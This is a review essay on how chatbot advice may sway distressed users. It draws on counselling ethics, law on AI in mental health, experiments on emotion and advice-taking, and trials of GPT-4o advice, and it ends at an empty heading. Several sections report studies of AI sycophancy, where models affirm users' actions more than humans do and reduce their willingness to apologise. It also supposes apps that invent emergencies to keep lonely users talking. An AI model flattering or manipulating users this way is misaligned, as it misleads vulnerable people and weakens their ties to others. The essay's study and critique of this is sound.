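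The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics requires counsellors to be aware of their own values and avoid imposing them on clients. Barnett and Teehan (2022) explain in *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy* that counsellors also may not refer a client elsewhere solely because of their own personal values. They describe a graduate student whose programme dismissed her after she insisted on her right to tell gay clients that being gay is immoral. A rule against imposing values works best in blatant cases like this one and helps less with unintended influence. Barnett and Teehan note that clients may adopt a therapist's values even when the therapist isn't trying to influence them.

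Mitchell (1993), in *When the Values of Clients and Counsellors Clash*, recommends disclosure. If a counsellor has strong convictions about an issue that a client's problem involves, such as abortion, the counsellor should declare them before starting and obtain the client's consent. Mitchell recognises that disclosure can backfire, because some clients will defer to whatever the counsellor believes. If a client seems likely to do so, he recommends telling them about other services.

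### Four models of the adviser

Doctors face a similar choice when a decision depends on what the patient values. Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) compares four ways of handling it. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the patient's values, and each would lead to a different answer if the woman asked whether she should leave her partner.

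| Model | Assumption about her values | Answer to "Should I leave him?" |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | The adviser can tell what is good for her | Recommends leaving or staying, and selects information that will win her agreement |
| Informative | She knows her values and lacks only facts | Explains what separation would mean for her money and housing and what couples counselling can offer, then leaves the choice to her |
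| Interpretive | Her values are unclear to her or in conflict | Asks what the relationship and the missed holidays mean to her, then suggests which choice fits her answers |
| Deliberative | Her values are open to discussion and may develop | Discusses how much loyalty she owes him, gives a view with reasons, and leaves the choice to her |

The informative answer seems safest for a chatbot, but it helps the woman little if she is asking because she doesn't know how to weigh loyalty against independence. The Emanuels generally prefer the deliberative model, in which the doctor acts as a friend or teacher and may try to persuade but not coerce. But they limit it to health-related values and acknowledge the objection that doctors have no special knowledge of which values matter most. This objection is stronger for a chatbot, which advises on every part of life and has heard only one side of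 the quarrel.

The interpretive model seems the most respectful, since it works with the woman's own values, but it is also the easiest to misuse without anyone noticing. The Emanuels warn that doctors may unwittingly present their own values as the patient's, and that patients overwhelmed by illness may accept this too easily. A chatbot that tells a tearful user what she "really" wants is doing something similar. The deliberative adviser is more open about taking a position.

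Asking about someone's values can also divert attention from other parts of a problem. *Value Work* (2026), based on interviews with 51 American therapists, describes how they turn political material into discussions of personal, moral or existential values. If the partner keeps cancelling holidays because his brother is ill and has no other help, finding the brother a carer may be more useful to the couple than clarifying the woman's values.

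No single model suits every conversation. The Emanuels accept paternalism in emergencies, and a chatbot should likewise be direct with a user whose husband is hitting her. With the woman at midnight, it should probably ask about both sides, give any opinion openly, and point out that she doesn't have to decide tonight.

### Which safeguards carry over to chatbots

Besides using good conversational technique, therapists work under rules that limit the harm a therapist with poor judgement or bad motives can do. AI developers could copy some of these rules more easily than others.

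Chatbot developers can adopt part of therapy's approach to consent. They can publish the principles they train a chatbot on, much as Mitchell wants counselling agencies to publicise their outlook. But a model may have slants its developer didn't intend, and the developer can't disclose a slant it hasn't measured. Few users read such documents, least of all during a crisis. A brief statement in the conversation that the chatbot has heard only one side would probably help more.

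A duty of loyalty would be harder to transfer, because it conflicts with some ways of making money. Barnett and Teehan explain that a licence obliges therapists to make the client's best interests their primary concern, and that under the principle of autonomy they should not foster dependence. A company that earns more when users return every night has an incentive to foster it. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating some technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors already owe duties to shareholders, which would conflict with loyalty to users wherever exploiting users is profitable.

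Supervision may be the therapy safeguard that chatbot developers could improve on. Human supervisors usually learn about a session from the therapist's own account or an occasional recording, whereas developers can use software to check thousands of conversations for one-sided advice. When a counsellor's values clash with a client's, Mitchell suggests consulting a colleague whose values are closer to the client's. Developers could similarly have people with differing views on family and marriage review samples of conversations. This matters more for chatbots than for therapists because a slant in a popular model affects everyone who asks it for advice, rather than one therapist's clients. Reviewers would need strict privacy rules, however, because people tell chatbots things they tell no one else.

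Dual roles are a more basic problem. The APA's ethics code requires psychologists to avoid a second relationship with a client, such as a business partnership, if it could impair their judgement or exploit the client. It forbids sexual relationships with current clients. A companion app that plays a user's boyfriend and also advises her about her real one combines roles that a therapist must keep separate. A general assistant has a milder version of this problem, because people who trust it with spreadsheets may also come to trust its views on marriage.

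Therapists also plan for the end of treatment. The APA code requires psychologists to end therapy when it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it or isn't benefiting. A chatbot is available indefinitely, unless the company withdraws the model, which it may do without regard to how the user is doing. Developers could have the chatbot notice when a user has brought up the same quarrel ten times and encourage her to talk to her sister or a counsellor. They could also give notice before withdrawing a model that people rely on.

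All these duties depend on accountability. A client can sue a therapist for malpractice or complain to a licensing board, which can end the therapist's career. No board licenses chatbots, so a user who believes one harmed her generally has to rely on consumer protection or product liability law. She would find it especially hard to prove that a year of slanted replies had changed her values, and she might have no financial loss to show.

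### Professional guidance and law on AI in mental health support

The APA issued a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It warns people not to substitute them for care from a qualified professional, because evidence and regulation are still inadequate to ensure their safety and effectiveness. It also calls for measures to prevent unhealthy dependence, extra protection for children and other vulnerable people, and better access to human care. Clinicians should ask patients whether they use chatbots. A therapist who knows that a client has been discussing her marriage with a chatbot can review the replies with her, a kind of supervision that developers are not required to provide.

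Several American states have passed laws on AI in mental health care, but they regulate different things. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, under certain conditions, for supplementary support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients therapeutically. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. A Nevada law, also passed in 2025, prohibits AI providers from claiming their systems can deliver mental health care.

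Utah allows mental health chatbots, but since May 2025 they have had to disclose that they are not human, and their suppliers may not sell users' identifiable health information or use what users type to target most advertising. The rules on data and advertising come closest to a duty of loyalty, because they stop a company from profiting in certain ways from what a distressed user confides.

Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their advice. The other covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that some general assistants may qualify. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors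 to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

These laws deal mainly with false credentials, privacy and suicide risk. The woman's question about her partner involves none of these, and a general assistant that answers it without claiming to offer therapy probably falls outside the Illinois ban. A chatbot could meet every requirement of California's companion law and still give her a one-sided account of what she owes him.

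## What emotional vulnerability is and whether it makes people easier to sway

Many of these rules give extra protection to vulnerable people, so whoever applies them has to decide who is vulnerable. There are serious problems with the best-known experiments supporting the common intuition that people are easier to influence when they are distressed, lonely or going through upheaval. Researchers have hardly tested this intuition with chatbots.

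### Three accounts of vulnerability

The traditional way to define vulnerability is to list groups of people. American rules on human research require extra safeguards for children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. Such a list is easy to apply, since a company can ask users their age. But the woman who quarrelled with her partner may not belong to any of these groups, and a man whose bipolar disorder has been under control for ten years may judge advice as well as anyone.

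Vulnerability can also mean a temporary state that anyone can enter and leave. The woman is vulnerable at midnight but perhaps not after breakfast. This definition misses people who are vulnerable even when calm. The student who spent a year asking a chatbot about family obligations may never have been upset while doing so, and a ten-year-old is vulnerable because of their age, even when cheerful.

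The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people are vulnerable to someone in particular. On this view, the student is vulnerable to the chatbot because she trusts it, it seems to know more than she does, and she has no other confidant. Courts reason similarly when they presume that a solicitor has influence over a client. But a newly widowed man who opens a chatbot for the first time at three in the morning may be too exhausted to question what it tells him, even though he has no relationship with it.

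The bioethicist Florencia Luna offers a way to combine these accounts in *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009). She describes vulnerability as layers that depend on circumstances and can be removed one at a time, rather than as a label that a person either has or lacks. In her example, being a woman does not in itself make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that restricts reproductive rights adds a layer, and poverty adds another. The woman at midnight is exhausted, has nobody else awake to talk to, and is getting advice from a chatbot that has only her side of the story. Sleep would help with the exhaustion, calling her sister would help with the isolation, and a few questions about her partner's reasons could make the account less one-sided.

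Nearly everyone has some layer of vulnerability, so critics can fairly say that the approach doesn't tell a developer whom to protect first. Luna later proposed giving priority to layers that trigger others. Loneliness may be one of these, if a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night loses touch with friends.

### Experiments on anger, gratitude and anxiety

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice with an estimation task. Participants make a guess, see someone else's guess, and then revise their own. The researchers calculate how far each participant moved:

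weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

If someone guesses that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, sees an estimate of 170 and settles on 160, the weight of advice is 0.5. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. When the guesser and the adviser are equally well informed, 0.5 is sensible, but most people give advice less weight.

Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, used this task to test the effect of emotions unrelated to the advice. They had 109 students guess the weights of three people from photographs. The students then watched a film clip of a man being treated unfairly, of a man receiving an unexpected favour, or of fish on a reef, to make them angry, grateful or neither. After a short writing task, they saw guesses supposedly made by another participant and revised their own. The weight of advice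 averaged 0.17 in the angry group, 0.27 in the neutral group and 0.55 in the grateful group. Compared with the neutral group, gratitude raised it by a Cohen's d of 1.16 and anger lowered it by 0.58. A second experiment with 107 people gave nearly the same results, and differences in trust in the adviser statistically accounted for most of the effect.

The advice was good, and the grateful students, who were easier to sway, made more accurate final guesses than the other groups. They were off by 13.6 pounds on average, compared with 17.3 in the neutral group and 19.4 in the angry group. Whether relying more on advice is harmful therefore depends on how good the advice is and whether people can tell.

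*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments on anxiety and advice. In the first, 102 students watched a clip of either a climbing accident or fish, then chose whether to see someone else's guesses. Of the anxious students, 90% asked for advice, compared with 72% of the others. Among those who asked, the weight of advice averaged 0.55 for the anxious students and 0.39 for the others (d of nearly 0.8). In a later experiment, anxiety again raised the weight of advice but anger lowered it, so the effect does not extend to every unpleasant emotion.

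The anxious participants also seemed worse at telling good advice from bad. In one experiment, 118 students guessed the value of coins in jars. Some learned that their adviser had been accurate 80% of the time, and others 50%. Students in the neutral group gave the better adviser a weight of 0.34 and the worse one 0.11, while anxious students gave both a weight of about 0.6. In another experiment, some students learned that their adviser would earn more if they guessed too high. The neutral group gave this adviser a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.34 for an adviser who would earn more if they guessed accurately. Anxious students again gave both about 0.6. If the same is true of chatbots, disclosing that a company profits from frequent use would help least when users are anxious.

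Gino and colleagues attribute the effect to self-confidence. Anxious participants were less confident in their own judgement, and this statistically accounted for much of their reliance on advice. They also did worse on a test of attention, but that did not explain the reliance. The finding about bad advice is statistically weaker than the finding about reliance. It depends on the quality of advice mattering less to anxious people than to others, and in two of the four experiments that tested this, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

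### How far to trust these experiments

A bigger problem is that the co-authors cannot check the data. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard University dismissed Francesca Gino, the first author of both papers, after allegations of research fraud, which she denies. Chavez's *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed her claims against Harvard in November 2026 but stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct. She has asked him to reconsider one of the eight claims, as Chavez and Devine Guzmán report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (2026). Neither of the papers on emotion and advice is among the four that the research blog Data Colada challenged in 2023.

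Some of Gino's co-authors have since published what they know about where their shared data came from on the website Many Co-Authors. For the anxiety paper, both co-authors say that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they don't know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. Schweitzer says that Gino was also involved in collecting the data for both experiments in the 2008 paper, and that he never had the raw data. Confidence in the results therefore has to come from replications, although none of this shows that they are false.

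The size of some effects is another reason for caution. In the second experiment on gratitude, watching a clip of less than four minutes and writing about it raised trust in an unknown participant by 2.5 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is larger than the height difference between men and women.

*Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator* (Kalker, 2020), an independent master's thesis, compared gratitude, anger and a neutral state in 152 people recruited online and found much smaller effects.

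| Average weight of advice | Gino and Schweitzer, first experiment | Gino and Schweitzer, second experiment | Kalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Gratitude | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Kalker's differences are in the same direction but not statistically significant. Her neutral group felt almost as grateful as neutral, which makes comparisons with that group unreliable. The other two groups did feel grateful and angry as intended, and the gap in their use of advice was 0.03, compared with 0.38 in the first of the original experiments. With about 50 people in each group, her data are compatible with a true gap of up to roughly 0.10. One thesis is not conclusive, and Kalker cites a 2014 study by other researchers that did find effects of emotion. Still, if ordinary moods change how people use advice, the effect is probably much smaller than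 the 2008 paper suggests. Kalker did not test anxiety, the emotion most relevant to a distressed user.

Sadness may even make people harder to persuade with bad arguments. In *Mood and Persuasion* (1990), Herbert Bless and colleagues put students in a good or bad mood and had them listen to strong or weak arguments for higher student fees. Only the strong arguments persuaded the sad students, while both kinds persuaded the happy students about equally. A common explanation is that a bad mood signals that something is wrong and prompts people to think more carefully. This experiment is also old, and mild sadness in a laboratory is very different from grief.

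The woman at midnight is probably angry with her partner, afraid of being alone and sad about the relationship. These studies suggest that such emotions could push her in different directions. But they measured guesses about weights and coins, or opinions about fees, so they can't show whether distress makes someone's value priorities easier to shift. Gino and Schweitzer argue that emotions caused by the decision itself should have stronger effects than emotions caused by a film clip. This is plausible, but emotions about the decision also carry relevant information. If the woman is angry about the cancelled holidays, her anger shows that they matter to her.

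### Research with AI advisers

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to distress or calm before an AI system advised them. Luettgau and colleagues, for instance, randomised what the chatbot did but not how participants felt. Researchers can compare users who bring serious problems with users who bring minor ones, or check whether conversations with signs of vulnerability are rated as carrying a higher risk of disempowering the user. But distressed people differ from others in many ways, including how much they need advice, so if they follow more of it, they may have good reason to.

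Anxiety could affect how people take advice from chatbots more than it did in the coin experiments. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* suggests that anxious people want emotional support from an adviser as well as information, and that a benevolent adviser can provide that support. Chatbots are usually warm, whereas the advisers in the coin experiments supplied only numbers.

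Calm users may be easy to influence too. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Of the characteristics examined, only information suggesting the advice was good uniquely predicted how much weight people gave it. A chatbot's fluent, confident answer may make its advice seem good to anyone, whatever their mood.

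### How often people in crisis use ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would overstate the total.

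ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer calculated that the estimates amounted to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, gives no new prevalence figures. If the 2025 rates still hold, every additional 100 million weekly users would add about 150,000 people to each of the two larger groups.

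These estimates are uncertain because the conditions are so rare. Suppose 700 of every million users have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other users. It would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. If the company simply counted the flagged users, its estimate would be more than twice the true number. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

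A detector can also miss a crisis when no single message reveals it. A question that looks harmless may be a warning sign if the person mentioned despair earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where its safeguards need strengthening. In 2026 the company introduced short notes about earlier warning signs, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests on difficult long conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

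The woman at midnight would probably not appear in any of these statistics, because she isn't suicidal or psychotic and may have no attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to how many users are vulnerable in the broader sense, and a company that protects only the people it flags will miss most vulnerable users. Detection could also do harm, because a system that detects loneliness well enough to protect users could also be used to keep them talking.

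### Whether EU law covers passing distress

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

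The list of grounds mostly follows the group account of vulnerability. A distressed 15-year-old could fall under the ban because of her age. An adult with long-term depression might qualify through disability, which the Act defines in terms of long-term impairments, including mental ones. But one terrible night after a breakup is not a disability or, in any ordinary sense, a social or economic situation.

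The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 largely confirm this reading. Under the guidelines, some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, can count as a social or economic situation. Loneliness and grievances do not, because anyone can experience them, whatever their social or economic position. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly.

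Lonely or distressed adults may still have protection under a neighbouring ban on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It protects everyone, but applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion app that invents an emergency whenever a lonely user tries to log off might meet this test. A sympathetic reply that dwells on the cancelled holidays almost certainly would not, even if the woman was in no state to notice what it left out.

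## Whether AI advice changes what people decide and do

To show that a chatbot distorts people's behaviour, researchers must first show that it changes their behaviour. They rarely see whether a participant later apologised, resigned or moved out. Most ask people what they did or intend to do, and the answers are easy to misread without a suitable comparison group.

### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

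The most direct evidence comes from the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In July 2025, the 2,302 participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Participants in eight of the nine conditions discussed a personal problem, and those in the ninth discussed a hobby. About 95% of all participants returned for the follow-up two to three weeks later.

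Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed a hobby. The hobby chatbot had no instructions to give advice, but it still made about two suggestions in every five exchanges.

Nearly 60% of people in the hobby group also reported following casual suggestions about a hobby, so a high rate like the 75.6% is not specific to personal advice. As Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, some people probably remember following more advice than they did or give the answer they think the researchers want. Others would have taken the step anyway. For example, a man who already meant to see his doctor counts as having followed advice if his chatbot recommended it.

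The difference between the two figures is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 10 to 22. This difference doesn't measure the effect of advice on decisions either, because the two groups received different advice about different subjects. People with a personal problem usually have more reason to act than people with a hobby, and their chatbots gave more advice per message. But trying a new recipe takes less effort than confronting a manager, so the gap might understate how persuasive the personal advice was.

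The trial cannot show how many decisions the chatbot changed, because it did not include people with similar problems who received no advice. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people to talk honestly with their partners, and 76 do so within three weeks. If 70 out of 100 similar people would have had that talk without advice, the chatbot changed about six decisions, but if only 20 would have, it changed about 56.

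The eight advice conditions can be compared more directly, because everyone in them discussed a personal problem. Giving the chatbot the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be negligible. These personalised conversations did not contain more advice, which suggests that the advice fitted people's circumstances better, or at least seemed to. Luettgau and colleagues think that commercial chatbots could have a larger effect because they may remember hundreds of earlier conversations, but the study did not test this. Instructing the chatbot to recommend concrete steps, or to stress safety, made no detectable difference.

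People followed advice on serious matters as well as trivial ones. Of those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity. The rate was highest among people with moderately severe problems. The researchers also had a language model rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main recommendation in each conversation was. These ratings did not predict whether people followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% when the stakes were high.

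Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not rely on AI less when more is at stake. This may be right, but the researchers did not assign people to serious or trivial problems, and a chatbot may give more cautious advice about serious ones, such as seeing a doctor about chest pain, which is sensible to follow however high the stakes. Most participants also brought relatively minor issues, so the trial offers little evidence about decisions such as whether to end a six-year relationship.

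People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This correlation is some evidence against the idea that they only reported things they had already planned to do. The chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice, but in an unplanned analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice.

Discussing a problem with the chatbot brought no lasting gain in well-being over discussing a hobby. The researchers measured well-being with a single score that combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and other topics. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off, relative to where they started, than people who had discussed a hobby. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. At that point, participants with a personalised chatbot were doing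 slightly better than those without one, but no better than the hobby group. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who had not, but this was just as true of hobby advice, so it may only reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions, or who says so.

Every group in the trial had a conversation, so the trial cannot show whether talking to GPT-4o was better than talking to nobody. Two to three weeks is also a short time to judge a decision such as changing jobs. The researchers found little sign of harm, since symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened at similar rates in every group. But they used a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Fewer than one in a thousand replies were potentially harmful, but ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have that filter.

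### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot can also influence people by approving of what they have already done. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A reply can be sycophantic in this sense even if it contradicts the user, such as telling someone who thinks they did something wrong, "You did what's right for you."

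Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that on average the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test set contained 3,027 general requests for advice, and humans affirmed the action in 39% of these cases. Another contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. In all the selected posts, the vote had gone against the poster, but the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The models also affirmed 47% of statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

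The human rate is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, which makes the 51% look especially bad by comparison. Some commenters probably sided with the post's author and were outvoted. Developers have also released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so these rates may no longer hold. Experiments on how people respond to flattery should stay relevant for longer.

Whether the models affirm people too often also depends on which humans they should resemble. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded to the paper in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in the same journal, *Science*. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal effect but questioned how to interpret them. The main objection, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to real social life, where people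 flatter one another too. Meng also warned that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic and less useful.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider and an assistant. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and their findings held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead. They left open whether people close to the user would side with the user more or less often.

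Some users believe that friends give more biased advice than AI does. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle their relationships. Most said that friends and family tend to support them unconditionally, and that they went to AI for a neutral view. One student said that only AI could give her an objective answer. If they are right about their friends, a sycophantic chatbot may be no more biased than the people they would otherwise have asked. But people can more easily allow for bias in a friend they know is loyal than in a chatbot they believe is neutral.

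### Three experiments on interpersonal conflict

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of such replies in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the Reddit vote. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or an unsycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

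| Sycophantic compared with unsycophantic replies | First vignette experiment | Second vignette experiment | Live chats about real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The live chats are a better guide to how users respond, and the effects there were less than half as large as in the first vignette experiment. On 7-point scales, the gaps in the live chats were about 1.0 point for people's belief that they had been right and 0.5 for their willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were smaller perhaps because people in a real quarrel can compare the chatbot's reply with their own memories, whereas people reading a vignette know only what is written there.

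The researchers measured a moral judgement (whether people believed they had been right) and an intention to act (whether they were willing to repair the relationship). In the live chats and the first vignette experiment, people who had received sycophantic replies trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

Making replies less warm or disclosing that an AI wrote them did not significantly change people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. In one vignette experiment, half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. In the other, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was more objective, and participants frequently described sycophantic chatbots as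 "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain part of their effect.

### Which chatbot moved people

The sycophantic chatbot endorsed what participants had done and the other chatbot disapproved, so the experiments compared the effects of approval and criticism. In the live chats, the results imply that people rated how right they had been at roughly 5.2 out of 7 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show how much of that gap came from approval making people surer they were right and how much came from criticism making them doubt themselves.

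Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. The sycophantic chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment still shows roughly what would happen if developers replaced those models with more critical ones. It doesn't show how the commercial models affect someone who would otherwise have asked nobody.

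It also doesn't show who was mistaken. The Reddit vote at least supports the criticism in the vignettes, but some participants in the live chats may have been in the right. A chatbot that told them they were wrong would have made their judgement worse.

In a later preregistered study, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, asked 1,099 people to consider conflict scenarios after a single conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or make them less likely to take that person's perspective.

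This result makes it more likely that criticism produced much of the gap in the earlier experiments, but doesn't prove it. The two teams measured different outcomes, and someone can become more confident that she acted well without thinking worse of the other person. The study could also have missed a small effect. If the researchers split the participants evenly into two groups, they would probably have detected a Cohen's d of 0.2 but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

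Flattery did affect how people felt about talking to someone close to them, even compared with a neutral chatbot. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people named a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult, and then discussed a personal situation with a chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make this person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). One flattering conversation might therefore do more to stop the woman from ringing her sister than to change whom she blames for the quarrel, although the experiment did not measure whether people made fewer calls.

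### Intentions and actions

None of these ratings measures what people went on to do. Cheng and colleagues came closest by analysing letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In the unsycophantic condition, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. The letters are more concrete evidence than ratings, but the analysis was exploratory, and an apology written for a study carries little of the risk of a real one, which may be rejected or may reopen an argument that both people would rather forget.

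People's stated intentions give some information about whether they will follow advice. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report weeks later that they had. But both answers were self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice to seem consistent. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with a sycophantic chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with a neutral one.

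Researchers can avoid this problem when the choice takes place inside the experiment, because they can observe what people do instead of relying on their later accounts. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Leib and colleagues in which people who had read AI advice promoting dishonesty lied more to earn money. However, lying for money in an experiment is very different from leaving a partner, and it would be unethical to give people bad advice about a real relationship to see whether they take it.

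### Whether people weigh the reasons

The idea that openly stated advice leaves people free to disagree assumes that they consider the reasons for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this assumption with everyday dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, but did not have to face the consequences of that choice themselves.

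In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice that GPT-4o had written. The researchers told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to their answers, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

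In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless answers. It advised one participant, whose teammates were not doing their share of a group project, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this chatbot as far less trustworthy than the helpful one. When it then gave sensible-sounding advice about the laptop or a similar dilemma, it still shifted their answers about as much as the helpful chatbot did with the same advice.

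In the third study, all 663 participants received selfish advice. Some saw sensible reasons for it, some saw only a recommendation and a restatement of the facts, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it.

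Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice unless something in it looks obviously wrong. *Justification optional*, a separate experiment with 1,269 people, also found that participants accepted moral advice as readily without reasons as with them. This was true whether the researchers attributed the advice to a chatbot or a human adviser, so the tendency is not specific to AI.

Another possible explanation for the laptop result is that the sensible reasons told participants little they had not already considered, since everyone can see that $300 is more than $200. Reasons might matter more when they contain something new, such as a fact about tenancy law or a partner's likely point of view. The third study also had no group that answered the question twice without advice, so some of the 7-point shift may have come from answering a second time.

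Still, the results are a warning about relying on users to catch bad advice. The woman is much more likely to notice if a chatbot gives her an absurd reason to leave than if it gives her a one-sided reply in which every sentence is reasonable.

### Evidence that chatbots help

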